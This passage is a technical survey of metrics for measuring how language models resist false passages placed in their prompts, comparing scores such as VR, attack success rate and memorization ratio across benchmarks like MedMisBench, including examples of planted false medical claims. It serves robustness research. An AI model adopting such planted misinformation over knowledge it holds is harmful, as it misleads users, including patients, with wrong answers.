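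Researchers who study how people use AI advice face a similar problem. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's reliance level as how often they choose the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker with the same information, and it depends on how often the person and the AI are each right. In Ying and colleagues' test, the passage is right on every unknown question and wrong on every known one. A model should therefore follow the passage at a rate of 1 − p. If it does so and follows its memory otherwise, its DMSS is 2p − 1.

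Measured against that target, ChatGPT relies on the prompt too much, by 0.69, while Vicuna is off by only 0.05. But Vicuna is worse at choosing between prompt and memory, with an FR of 36. Its overall balance between the two is about right, but it often uses the wrong one for a given question. Guo and colleagues call the loss from such errors "discrimination loss", and the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little "reliance loss". DMSS can detect only reliance loss.

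The target also depends on which questions are asked. In Lai and Huang's test, GPT-5.1 could answer 1,422 of 1,825 questions about events between January 2020 and April 2024 on its own, so a perfect judge with its knowledge would score +0.56. DeepSeek-V3 could answer 749, which makes its target −0.18. The models could correctly answer few questions about events after their training ended, so the target for all of them would be well below zero on those questions.

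The figures in *ClashEval* show how much this could matter for a real model. Claude Opus gave the altered document's answer 31.3% of the time when only its memory was right, and repeated its own wrong answer 4.2% of the time when only the document was right. Its DMSS would be 0.272p − 0.859(1 − p). Without a document, Opus could answer 11% of the questions about news and 72% of those about Olympic records. Suppose, as a simplification, that its four rates were the same for both subjects. It would then score −0.74 on news, which is clearly "dependent", and −0.05 on Olympic records, which is "rational".

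This part of the problem has an easy fix, which is to weight the two halves equally, as FR does:

½(VR − N) + ½(S − RR)

A perfect judge now scores 0 regardless of what it knows. Opus would score −0.29 and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model in the same test, would score −0.57, so GPT-4o leaned more toward the document. But the even guesser and the coin tosser also score 0, so this version still doesn't distinguish good judgment from chance.

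### Reading the two scores together

Ying and colleagues acknowledge that when their score, DMSS, is near 0, it is hard to tell whether a model "genuinely integrates both sources or randomly selects an option", and they recommend also looking at factual robustness (FR). In the version they published in 2024, they renamed the middle style "rational/irrational" and used FR to decide which label applies.

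In clear cases, FR helps distinguish judges with the same DMSS. With p at one half, the even guesser, the coin tosser and the perfect judge all have a DMSS of 0, but their FRs are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. GPT-4 and Bard, with FRs of 69 and 61 out of 100, did better than guessing or coin-tossing would predict, but both are still far enough from a perfect score that calling them "rational" overstates how well they did.

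FR can also show whether a change to a system improves its judgment or only makes it rely more on memory. Wu and colleagues compared the probability of GPT-4o's answer with the document to that of its closed-book answer, each relative to its usual level, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, although the model also kept wrong closed-book answers more often. When they instead switched to the closed-book answer at random, often enough to keep wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy was only 57.5%.

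FR and DMSS are much less informative in the middle of the scale. Suppose a model judges half of the questions in each set correctly and declines to answer the rest. Its VR and RR are both 0.5, so its FR is 0.5, and with p at one half its DMSS is 0. The coin tosser has the same FR and DMSS, even though it gives a wrong answer half of the time and the cautious model never does. Someone choosing between them would have to see N and S.

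A model can have an FR of 0.5 without choosing blindly. Llama-3 scored 50.0%, and Wu and colleagues describe it as near random at deciding between its memory and the document. But it followed the document 79% of the time when only the document was right, and 53% of the time when only its memory was right. A model choosing blindly would have followed the document equally often in both cases. Llama-3's average is low partly because many of its answers matched neither source, 26% when only its memory was right and 17% when only the document was.

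Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint signals, separately measures sensitivity, which is how well someone tells two kinds of cases apart, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they act. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, show why a single accuracy score can't replace these two measures. They tested two small models that had to decide when to use an external tool. The models' balanced accuracies, which like FR weight both kinds of cases equally, were nearly equal at 0.65 and 0.64, but one model rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have.

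The standard formulas use a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, with z as the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here a hit is following a true passage and a false alarm is following a false one, so H is RR and F is N. GPT-4o was worse than Opus at telling true passages from false ones, with a sensitivity of about 1.0 compared with about 1.8. It was also more ready to follow the document, with a criterion of −0.8 compared with −0.4, where a lower number means greater readiness. These figures are rough, because H and F come from different questions, and a model may abandon an answer more easily when its confidence in that answer was low to begin with.

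Studies of people who take advice from AI often report the two directions separately. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses "relative self-reliance" for keeping a correct decision against wrong advice and "relative AI-reliance" for switching to correct advice. These are close counterparts of VR and RR. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that assessed both photographs and specifications. When people could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was right 75% of the time, so following it more often could make people more accurate without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

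### The cells that FR leaves out

FR covers only the two cells in which exactly one source is right, so it does not measure what happens when memory and passage are both right or both wrong.

Models can also fail when their own knowledge and the passage are both right, but these failures don't lower FR. Lai and Huang gave GPT-5.1 true passages about events from before its training ended. When the prompt also let it use its own knowledge, it answered 92.3% of the questions correctly. When the prompt told it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or abstain, it answered only 62.5% correctly and abstained on almost all the rest. That is about 1,140 correct answers, compared with 1,422 when it had no passage. With a true passage, it therefore failed on at least 280, or about a fifth, of the questions it had answered correctly without one.

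FR also doesn't predict how often a model will be right in use. Suppose a share r of the passages is true, whether or not the model knows the answer. Let A be its accuracy on known questions with true passages, and B its accuracy on unknown questions with false ones. Its expected accuracy is then

pr·A + p(1 − r)·VR + (1 − p)r·RR + (1 − p)(1 − r)·B

If p is 0.8 and r is 0.9, the four weights are 72%, 8%, 18% and 2%. FR gives no weight to the most common case and equal weight to the 8% and 18% cases.

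This can matter when choosing between two models. Suppose one has a VR of 90% and an RR of 50%, the other has a VR of 50% and an RR of 90%, and they do equally well in the two remaining cases. Both have an FR of 70%. If nine in ten passages are true, the model with the higher RR is right 4 percentage points more often. If only half are true, the model with the higher VR is right 12 percentage points more often.

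## Other ways of counting answers, and how they rank models differently

VR measures how many of a model's correct answers stay correct after it is shown a false passage. Other researchers use much the same test and response groups, but they count different groups or divide by different totals. These choices can change which of two models looks better.

### The memorization ratio

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number, and replaced that answer throughout the accompanying passage. In one passage, the United States entered the First World War by declaring war on Taiwan instead of Germany. The researchers kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage. They then measured how often it still gave the original answer, p_o, and how often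 it gave the substitute, p_s. The memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The researchers considered a high ratio bad because they wanted to expose systems that repeat an answer from training and ignore the document they are given. They therefore hoped for the answer "Taiwan". Adding altered passages to the training data cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on questions from the training set, which they counted as a success. On the same questions, a model with a ratio of zero would have a VR of zero.

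When they replaced a number or date with something absurd, such as a person's name, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. They noted that such a high ratio might partly protect a system against planted misinformation.

The ratio leaves out every response that matches neither the original answer nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these. In 19, the model had made up an answer that wasn't in the passage. In eight, it had given the original or the substitute in slightly different words, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which the scoring program didn't count as a match.

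The ratio counts only original and substitute answers, so it can hide a large change in how often a system gives some other answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) repeated the test with a system trained on 50 passages per question. Given one altered passage, the system gave the original answer 0.3% of the time and the substitute 82.0% of the time, a ratio of 0.4%. Given 50 passages, it gave the original 1.1% of the time and the substitute 50.4% of the time, a ratio of 2.1%. Both ratios correctly show that the system hardly ever answered from memory, but they don't show that the share of answers matching neither option rose from about 18% to 49%.

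### Attack success rates

Studies of deliberate attacks tend to count failures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of initially correct answers that become incorrect after misleading context is added. The targeted attack success rate (TASR) is the share that change to the planted answer in particular. Every question in the known set ends up either correct or not, so

ASR = 1 − VR

as long as refusals count as incorrect. If they don't, the two can be far apart. Pham and Tran's Llama-3.1-8B, which declined to answer about two thirds of the time after reading false facts, has an ASR of 88% if a refusal counts as incorrect and 20% if it doesn't. Someone who left the refusals out of the total altogether would get about 63%.

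TASR doesn't count refusals as successes for the attacker, so it falls when a model refuses more often, even if the model gives no more correct answers. Wang and colleagues, who call TASR the lure rate, therefore report the shares of correct, planted, other and abstaining responses together, and keep all four in the denominator.

Some researchers count the planted answer as a success for the model. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for helping models use documents better. If a passage is relevant to the question, a model scores 1 for giving the answer the passage supports and 0 for anything else, even when the passage is false. On known questions with false passages, this score is the TASR. A model that always gave the planted answer would get full marks on this part of the benchmark and the worst possible result in a study of attacks.

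### Two models, three rankings

Suppose that two models each know the same 100 questions and then read a false passage for each one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the correct answer | 60 | 30 |
| Gives the planted answer | 40 | 20 |
| Gives another wrong answer | 0 | 50 |
| Memorization ratio | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| VR | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| TASR | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The models tie on the memorization ratio, A is better on VR, and B is better on TASR. To see why, let O be the share of answers that are neither correct nor planted. Then

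VR = M_R · (1 − O)

TASR = (1 − M_R) · (1 − O)

A larger O lowers VR and TASR in the same proportion and leaves the ratio unchanged. B therefore gets a better TASR than A only because it is wrong in more ways.

VR is the right measure for finding out how often users will still get the correct answer. TASR is better for finding out how often the model will give the answer planted in the false text, which might matter to a company worried that a competitor is seeding the web with the competitor's product name. TASR also counts planted answers that the model would have given by chance. The memorization ratio is for researchers who want to know how often the model answers from memory rather than from the false text, counting only answers that come from one of the two.

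If B's 50 other answers were refusals instead of wrong answers, B would be much safer to use, but none of the three scores would change.

### Noticing the error

A model can keep its correct answer without pointing out that the passage is false. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models point out such errors. Their benchmark, RGB, includes questions with documents in which the researchers had altered the answer. The prompt warned the model that the documents might contain errors and told it, if it found any, to write a set sentence about factual errors and then give the correct answer.

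The error detection rate is the share of responses that point out an error. The error correction rate is the share of those responses that also give the correct answer. On the English questions, ChatGPT had a detection rate of 7% and a correction rate of 57.14%. There were only 100 questions, so the correction rate is based on seven responses, four of which gave the correct answer. ChatGPT answered 89% of the questions correctly without documents, but only 9% with the false documents.

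Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all responses that both point out the error and correct it, which is 4% here. The detection rate alone is easy to inflate, because a model that began every answer with the set sentence would score 100%. That model would also report errors in true documents, so a detection rate should be reported with the false-alarm rate on those documents.

Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026) ran the test on GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*. The model detected 77% of the errors and corrected all the ones it detected, a large improvement over ChatGPT. However, the paper reports an accuracy of 71% with the false documents, which is too low for a model that corrected 77% of the errors. The mismatch is much larger in one of the team's own set-ups, which first turns the documents into a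 network of linked facts. In that set-up, GPT-4o-mini detected every error and corrected 85.85% of them, but its accuracy was only 35.35%. The researchers probably scored corrections and accuracy by different rules, and it is hard to say which figure to believe.

### Counting the questions a model never knew

VR, ASR and TASR use only questions that the model could answer alone. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses all questions. Its no-degradation rate is the share of questions on which a model does at least as well with retrieved documents as without them. The documents were ordinary search results from Wikipedia, with no planted errors.

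An answer that was wrong to begin with can't get worse, so it always counts in the model's favor. If a model knows a share p of the questions and keeps a share R of its correct answers, then

no-degradation rate = 1 − p(1 − R)

If two models both keep 80% of their correct answers, one that knows the answers to 30% of the questions scores 94%, and one that knows 70% scores 86%. The second model is no easier to mislead, but it scores lower because it has more correct answers to lose. Cao and colleagues found that larger models sometimes scored lower than smaller ones, and gave the same explanation.

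This makes the rate a poor way to compare how well models resist bad documents. It is more useful to someone who has already chosen a model and wants to know how often adding retrieval will make its answers worse.

### MedMisBench

Zhou and colleagues report both ASR and TASR for every system they tested on MedMisBench, so their results show how much the choice of measure matters. The benchmark has 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions from five existing collections. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true sentence supporting the correct option and a false sentence supporting each wrong one. In the main test, the model sees the question with only one of the false sentences.

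The 11 configurations cover seven models, four of them tested at two levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% without the false sentence to 38.0% with it. ASR averaged 51.5% and TASR 45.4%, so almost nine in ten of the lost correct answers changed to the planted option. Here are six of the configurations, with VR and the memorization ratio calculated from the published rates. All figures except the ratio are percentages.

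| Model (reasoning effort) | Accuracy without false text | VR | TASR | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (medium) | 81.3 | 63.9 | 34.4 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (minimal) | 71.0 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (medium) | 75.6 | 60.1 | 36.9 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 83.5 | 35.0 | 63.0 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0 | 34.9 | 44.8 | 0.44 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7 | 34.9 | 46.0 | 0.43 |

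The top two rows are a small, real example of the pattern in models A and B. GPT-5.4 has the best VR of all 11 configurations, Flash-Lite has the best TASR, and they tie on the memorization ratio. The differences are about one percentage point, which is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

The choice of measure matters more in the bottom three rows. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen and MedGemma all lost about 65% of their correct answers. When Gemini lost a correct answer, it almost always switched to the planted option, but Qwen and MedGemma gave some other wrong answer about 20% of the time. Gemini therefore has the worst TASR of the 11 models, while Qwen ranks sixth.

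That doesn't make Qwen a better choice for anyone. After reading the false sentences, it answered 27.1% of the questions correctly, but only about 16 of those percentage points came from questions it had answered correctly before. The rest came from the questions it had first got wrong, of which it now got about a fifth right. A false sentence supporting a wrong option can hardly have helped it find the correct answer, so many of Qwen's answers were probably unstable from the start.

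Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on the original questions, but when the false sentence was added to the prompt, GPT-5.4 was right 53.0% of the time and Gemini 29.9%. An ordinary medical exam would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order for anyone worried about false text in the prompt.

Extra reasoning effort lowered ASR by about three points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but raised it from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37.5% to 54.0% for Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite also answered more of the original questions correctly with more reasoning, but the harder questions this may have added to its known set can't fully explain its higher ASR. Adding questions to the known set can't reduce the number of answers a model keeps, yet Flash-Lite kept its correct answer on about 44% of all the benchmark's questions with minimal reasoning and only about 36% with medium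 reasoning.

### One false claim or several competing ones

Zhou and colleagues also showed the models all the sentences at once, the true one for the correct option and a false one for each wrong option. Average ASR fell from 51.5% to 18.7%, though MedGemma still lost 52.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 lost 4.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8.0%, so the gap between them shrank from 29 points to about 4.

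A model that follows its prompt will choose the false answer if the only added sentence supports it, but when every option has a supporting sentence, the prompt doesn't point to a single answer. ASR could therefore fall even if the model couldn't tell which sentence was true. For GPT-5.4 at least, the true sentence seems to have helped, since accuracy rose from 81.3% without any added text to 85.0%.

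Average accuracy in this mixed-evidence version was 70.5%, almost the same as the original 71.1%, but accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change from right to wrong. Qwen lost 41.1% of the answers it had originally got right, yet its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 49.5% because it gained more correct answers on other questions. Those gains would not help a patient who asked one of the questions it now got wrong.

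Results with mixed evidence can also depend heavily on the order of the passages. Wang and colleagues tested six open models: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. When the prompt contained both a true passage and a false one, the models gave the planted answer on 21.0% of known questions on average. The rate was 38.1% with the false passage first and 3.9% with the true passage first.

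Letting a model search for evidence can help too. Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a search tool on the 93 hardest questions in MedMisBench. With search, it lost 5 of the 31 answers it had first got right, compared with 22 of 27 without search. Flash-Lite improved less, with its loss rate falling from 78.3% to 40.7%. These samples are small, and the set of questions each model first got right changed when it could search.

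### Who seems to be speaking

MedMisBench presents each false claim as coming from the patient, as coming from an authority such as a guideline or hospital protocol, or with no source. One authority-framed claim begins, "The infection-control SOP treats fever, flank pain, and hematuria as pyelonephritis" (SOP means standard operating procedure). In a patient-framed claim, the patient's daughter blames her parent's symptoms on a vitamin deficiency.

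Average ASR was 69.5% for claims from an authority, 65.2% for claims without a source, and 18.5% for claims from patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort lost 94.1% of its correct answers to authority claims and 13.9% to patient claims. GPT-5.4 at medium effort lost 47.1% and 6.0%, but it did worst on claims without a source, losing 55.1%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed which kind of source each question had in a subset of 600, so the gap isn't due to patient claims being paired with easier questions.

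A model's overall ASR therefore depends on how many claims of each kind the benchmark contains. MedMisBench has roughly equal numbers of each. If all its claims had come from patients, the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 would have been about 8 points instead of 29.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reused 8,627 of the questions and found the same weak effect of patients' claims. It also compared the invented medical evidence with a bare statement that a particular wrong option was correct. All three models tested chose the planted option more often after the bare statement. GPT-5.4 chose it 49% of the time after the bare statement and 21% after the evidence. The rates were 62% and 43% for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 73% and 63% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A high TASR therefore may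 not mean that a model was persuaded by the false evidence.

### Checking the false sentences

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false sentences, so they might have been unusually effective against other Gemini models. To check, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new ones for 600 questions. ASR barely changed for Gemini 3.1 Pro (63.8% to 63.0%) and Qwen (61.3% to 61.5%), but rose from 35.0% to 40.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

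Gemini's poor result therefore doesn't come from reading sentences by a model of its own family. But GPT-5.4 wasn't one of the three models in this check, so it is unclear how well it would resist sentences it wrote itself. Claude's change of 5.6 points is also larger than its 3.8-point gap with GPT-5.4 in the main results, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence of which model is harder to mislead.

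A more serious problem is that some of the sentences may have changed the correct answer. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 questions and judged that the original answer was still the best one in 75 (84.3%), leaving at least some doubt about the other 14 questions. A made-up exception to a treatment rule might be close enough to real practice to make another option defensible. A model that changes its answer in such a case may be responding sensibly, but ASR counts the change as a failure.

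Suppose that 15.7% of the known questions are faulty. The average ASR on the sound questions would then be about 42%, or (51.5 − 15.7) / 84.3, if the models changed their answers on all the faulty ones, and about 61%, or 51.5 / 84.3, if they changed their answers on none of them. The same calculation gives a range of 24% to 43% for GPT-5.4 at medium effort and 58% to 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort. These ranges don't overlap, so faulty questions can't explain the gap between the two models unless they were much more common in Gemini's known set. The range for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 29% to 47%, which is too close to GPT-5.4's to separate those two models this way.

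The 15.7% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 89 questions, so chance could easily move it by several points. It may also be too high. At least 84% of the model responses in the review were wrong, compared with about 56% for the same three models on the whole benchmark. If models fail more often on faulty questions, the review contains a larger share of those questions than the benchmark does.

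The reviewers also rated how harmful each response could be. In 38.2% of cases, the model relied on the false claim and gave a wrong answer that could cause serious harm. The share rose to 44.6% among questions where the added sentence was clearly false, whereas one would expect it to fall if faulty questions caused most of the failures.

### Results for newer models

The main MedMisBench results cover only models from early 2026 or before. The results available for later models come from tests that count answers differently.

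*When Context Misleads* (2026) sorts responses into Reality, Context and Other, much like the groups behind the memorization ratio. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a Reality Rate of 13.56%, far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's VR of 35.0% on MedMisBench, but the two scores measure different failures. The prompts in *When Context Misleads* contain worked examples that follow a misleading rule, and in experiments with Qwen3 models, those examples were the main reason for the wrong answers. MedMisBench tests whether a model accepts one false sentence about medicine.

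*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-terra, the most accurate model on its medical questions, lost nearly half of its initially correct answers. GPT-5.4 lost 36.1% on MedMisBench, but these figures don't show which model is harder to mislead, because the attacker in the GPT-5.6-terra test gets ten attempts at each question and succeeds if any of them works. The ASR for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 5%, if only one attempt in ten worked on each lost question, to nearly 50%, if all ten did. GPT-5.4's 36.1% falls within that range.

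## Did the model know the answer before it read the false text?

VR, ASR and TASR all start from the known set, and in most of these tests a question enters that set after one correct closed-book answer. The model can get that answer right by guessing or through a slight preference for the right option. It may also link two names so strongly that it produces one whenever it reads the other, regardless of the question. If a false passage then changes the answer, VR falls even though the model had no firm knowledge of the answer.

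### How much of the known set is luck

The earlier estimate of Vicuna-13B's lucky guesses extends to any number of options. If a model knows a share κ of the questions and guesses evenly among k options on the rest, its closed-book accuracy A is

A = κ + (1 − κ)/k

Solving for κ gives the share it really knows, and from that the share of the known set that consists of lucky guesses:

κ = (kA − 1)/(k − 1)

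lucky share = (1 − A)/((k − 1)A)

The second formula is easier to understand by counting wrong answers. With four options, random guessing produces about three wrong answers for every right one. ChatGPT answered 34.6% of the MuSiQue questions correctly in Ying and colleagues' closed-book test, so out of 1,000 questions it would get 346 right and 654 wrong. If all 654 wrong answers were failed guesses, about 218 of the correct answers, or 63%, would be lucky guesses, and ChatGPT would have known the other 128. On SQuAD, where it got 65.3% right, the same calculation puts the share of lucky guesses at 18%.

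| Collection | Options | ChatGPT's accuracy (%) | Lucky share of known set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 4 | 34.6 | 63 |
| SQuAD | 4 | 65.3 | 18 |
| e-CARE | 2 | 81.5 | 23 |
| ECQA | 5 | 74.2 | 9 |

ChatGPT was most accurate on e-CARE, but a larger share of its correct answers came from lucky guesses there than on SQuAD, because a guess between two options is right half the time.

These figures assume that a model guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer, which isn't always true. Vicuna-13B scored below chance on MuSiQue, so this assumption gives an impossible estimate of roughly −10% for the share of answers it knew.

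The lucky shares in the table are too high if the model refused any questions, because refusals count as wrong answers and the formula treats every wrong answer as a failed guess. If ChatGPT declined half of the MuSiQue questions it didn't know and guessed on the other half, its lucky share would be 27%, not 63%.

Partial knowledge has the opposite effect. If ChatGPT could always rule out two of the four options on the SQuAD questions it didn't know, it would guess between the other two, and the lucky share would rise from 18% to 53%.

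### What luck does to VR

A model with ChatGPT's MuSiQue accuracy would look easy to mislead even if it never gave up a fact it knew. When it didn't know an answer, it could reasonably take one from the passage. It would then keep the 37% of its known set that it really knows and lose the 63% it had guessed correctly, so its VR would be about 0.37. If it instead ignored the passage and guessed again, a quarter of those lucky answers would be right a second time, and its VR would be about 0.53.

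Lucky answers might help explain one of Ying and colleagues' results. ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B had a lower VR on the factual questions (SQuAD and MuSiQue) than on the commonsense ones, and a higher RR. So the advantage the paper describes on factual questions is in using true passages, not in resisting false ones. If the models lost all their lucky answers and nothing else, ChatGPT's VR would be about 0.74 on the factual questions and 0.82 on the commonsense ones, and Vicuna's would be about 0.25 and 0.58. Luck could account for a gap of about 8 points for ChatGPT and about 33 points for Vicuna. Another possible cause is that the false passages for the factual questions were more misleading, as the human evaluators judged them to be.

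The same arithmetic can test whether the models abandoned answers they knew. If ChatGPT guessed evenly, about 1,680 of its roughly 7,340 known questions over the whole dataset were lucky guesses, and it really knew the other 5,660 or so. It gave the planted answer 3,902 times. Even if every lucky guess turned into a planted answer, more than 2,200 planted answers would have to come from questions it really knew. On that assumption, ChatGPT switched to the planted answer on at least about 39% of the questions it really knew.

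By contrast, about 2,580 of the 4,310 questions Vicuna was counted as knowing could have been lucky guesses, and it gave the planted answer only 2,496 times. Vicuna may well have exchanged facts it knew for planted answers, but these counts aren't enough to establish that, because every planted answer could have come on a question it had originally guessed.

### KScope

The obvious remedy is to ask more than once. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewords each question in 20 ways and draws 100 answers in total, at temperature 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Every question in the experiments has three options. Four statistical tests then sort each question by the pattern of its answers.

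The first test counts invalid answers, which include refusals and answers that aren't among the options. If significantly more than half of the 100 answers are invalid, the model's knowledge counts as absent. At the usual 5% significance level, the threshold is 59 invalid answers. The later tests use only the valid answers.

The next test is for uniform guessing. If a model that picks each option equally often could plausibly have produced the valid answers, the tested model's knowledge again counts as absent.

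The test for conflicting answers then looks for two options that stand out from the third. It compares three hypotheses, one for each pair of options, in which the pair share a high probability and the remaining option has a lower one. If more than one hypothesis fits significantly better than even guessing, KScope keeps the one that fits best. (With more than three options, this step repeats, dropping unlikely options until two remain.)

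The last test compares the two remaining options. If the model gives one significantly more often, it has one consistent answer. Otherwise, it has two conflicting answers. Also checking whether the correct answer is among them gives five statuses. The counts below are invented examples.

| Status | Correct option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent correct | 80 | 12 | 8 |
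| Conflicting correct | 46 | 44 | 10 |
| Absent | 35 | 33 | 32 |
| Conflicting wrong | 10 | 46 | 44 |
| Consistent wrong | 8 | 80 | 12 |

Xiao and colleagues show that a simpler approach, calculating the entropy of the answers, can't always distinguish a model split between two answers from one with a clear favorite. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is about 1.37 bits both for 45%, 45% and 10% and for 60%, 20% and 20%. KScope would classify the first set as conflicting and the second as consistent.

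However, a model can count as "consistent" here and still change its answer often. A model with the 60-20-20 pattern gives something other than its most common answer 40% of the time, and by my calculation, counts of 50, 30 and 20 would also pass all four tests.

Whether the top two options differ significantly depends on the number of samples as well as the size of the gap. Counts of 45 and 35 out of 100 would not differ significantly, but counts of 450 and 350 out of 1,000 would. Some answers classified as "conflicting" may therefore show a significant difference with more samples. Xiao and colleagues chose 100 samples because the classifications had stabilized by then, but they checked this with one model on one collection.

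Refusals cause another problem. A model that declined to answer 55 times and answered correctly 45 times would pass the first test and be classed as consistent correct. If it then declined again after reading a false passage, this would count as a loss in VR.

### What KScope found

Xiao and colleagues tested nine open models from three families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on two medical and two general collections of questions. Without any context, the models gave one consistent answer, right or wrong, more often than conflicting ones. When their answers conflicted, the correct one was usually among them. Within each family, larger models gave consistently correct answers more often, and all the models did so less often on the medical questions.

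The researchers then added passages that supported the correct answer. The share of consistent correct answers rose for every model on every collection. It rose most on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and least on Hemonc, a collection about cancer treatments. But in a few cases, such as Qwen-2.5-3B on one medical collection, absent knowledge also became more common. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the long passages confused the models.

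The results for consistent wrong answers matter most for RR, which counts both corrected beliefs and filled gaps in knowledge. KScope separates the two, and different changes seem to help with each. Shortening the passage while keeping its content and its overlap with the question helped in the other four statuses but not with consistent wrong answers. For those, naming a credible source in the prompt and telling the model to put the passage ahead of its memory worked better. The two changes together raised the rate of successful updates by 4.3% on average.

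All of these passages were true, so KScope's results don't show how models with different statuses respond to false ones. A straightforward extension would be to calculate VR separately for the consistent correct and conflicting correct questions, then draw another 100 answers with the false passage in the prompt. If a question went from consistent correct to conflicting correct, the passage would have weakened the model's answer without replacing it, which a single answer can't reveal. The drawback is that each condition would take almost 1.2 million answers for Ying and colleagues' 11,684 questions.

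### Cheaper filters

Requiring a second or third correct answer filters out many lucky guesses if the guesses are independent. On MuSiQue, the share of lucky guesses in ChatGPT's known set would fall from 63% to 30% with two required answers and to 10% with three. But the answers have to be able to differ, so the experimenter has to sample, reword the question or shuffle the options instead of repeating one prompt at temperature 0.

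*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) requires a model to answer two fixed wordings of a question correctly before pressuring the model, for instance by contradicting it or citing an authority. This check needs only one extra answer per question. But a model that tends to pick the right option without knowing the answer will often pass, because its two guesses aren't independent.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter. It samples repeated answers and keeps a question only if every model in the study gets it right at least 80% of the time. With ten answers and four options, a model guessing at random would reach 80% about once in 2,400 attempts. A model with a 60% chance of being right each time would pass about 17% of the time, so the filter is much better at removing blind guesses than weak preferences. It also excludes answers that the program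 can't read, so a model could pass based on only a few answers.

Of 142 suitable questions on health, psychology and economics, 86 passed this check for all five models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. In one of these questions, a young man has a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins, normal breath sounds and no audible heartbeat. The correct next step is to drain fluid from around the heart, but the false article recommends draining the space around the lungs and claims that breath sounds may remain "deceptively preserved".

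The models chose the false article's answer in most cases, although they had repeatedly answered these questions correctly without it. Lucky guesses can't explain this result, so it is much better evidence than a low VR on an unfiltered known set. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often. One remaining difference between the two runs is that the filter asked for only a letter, while the run with the article asked for a short justification first.

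In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a looser rule. They ask the model each question five times and keep the question if the most common answer appears at least three times, whether or not that answer is correct. They then look for cases where the model's usual answer is wrong and the passage is right, so their results are relevant to RR, not VR.

In those cases, the more often the model had repeated an answer, the more often it kept that answer after reading the passage. When all five answers had been different, it kept the chosen one only 3% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that this low rate may just reflect uncertainty rather than the passage's influence. A model that gives five different answers to the same question would rarely repeat any one of them even without a passage.

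Any such filter needs a threshold, and the choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which studies conflicts between older and newer facts in a model's memory, handles this well. It keeps a question only if the model gives the newer answer a high enough probability, then repeats the analysis with five thresholds. The models ranked in the same order at every threshold except possibly the strictest. If a study reports only one threshold, readers can't check whether its results depend on that choice.

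### What the filters throw away

Luo and colleagues' filter removed 39% of the suitable questions. Huang and colleagues' rule removed between 15% and 70%, depending on the collection.

| Collection | Questions | Kept by the three-in-five rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7,785 | 85 |
| SearchQA | 16,980 | 71 |
| Natural Questions | 7,314 | 60 |
| HotpotQA | 5,901 | 50 |
| SQuAD | 10,490 | 48 |
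| NewsQA | 4,212 | 30 |

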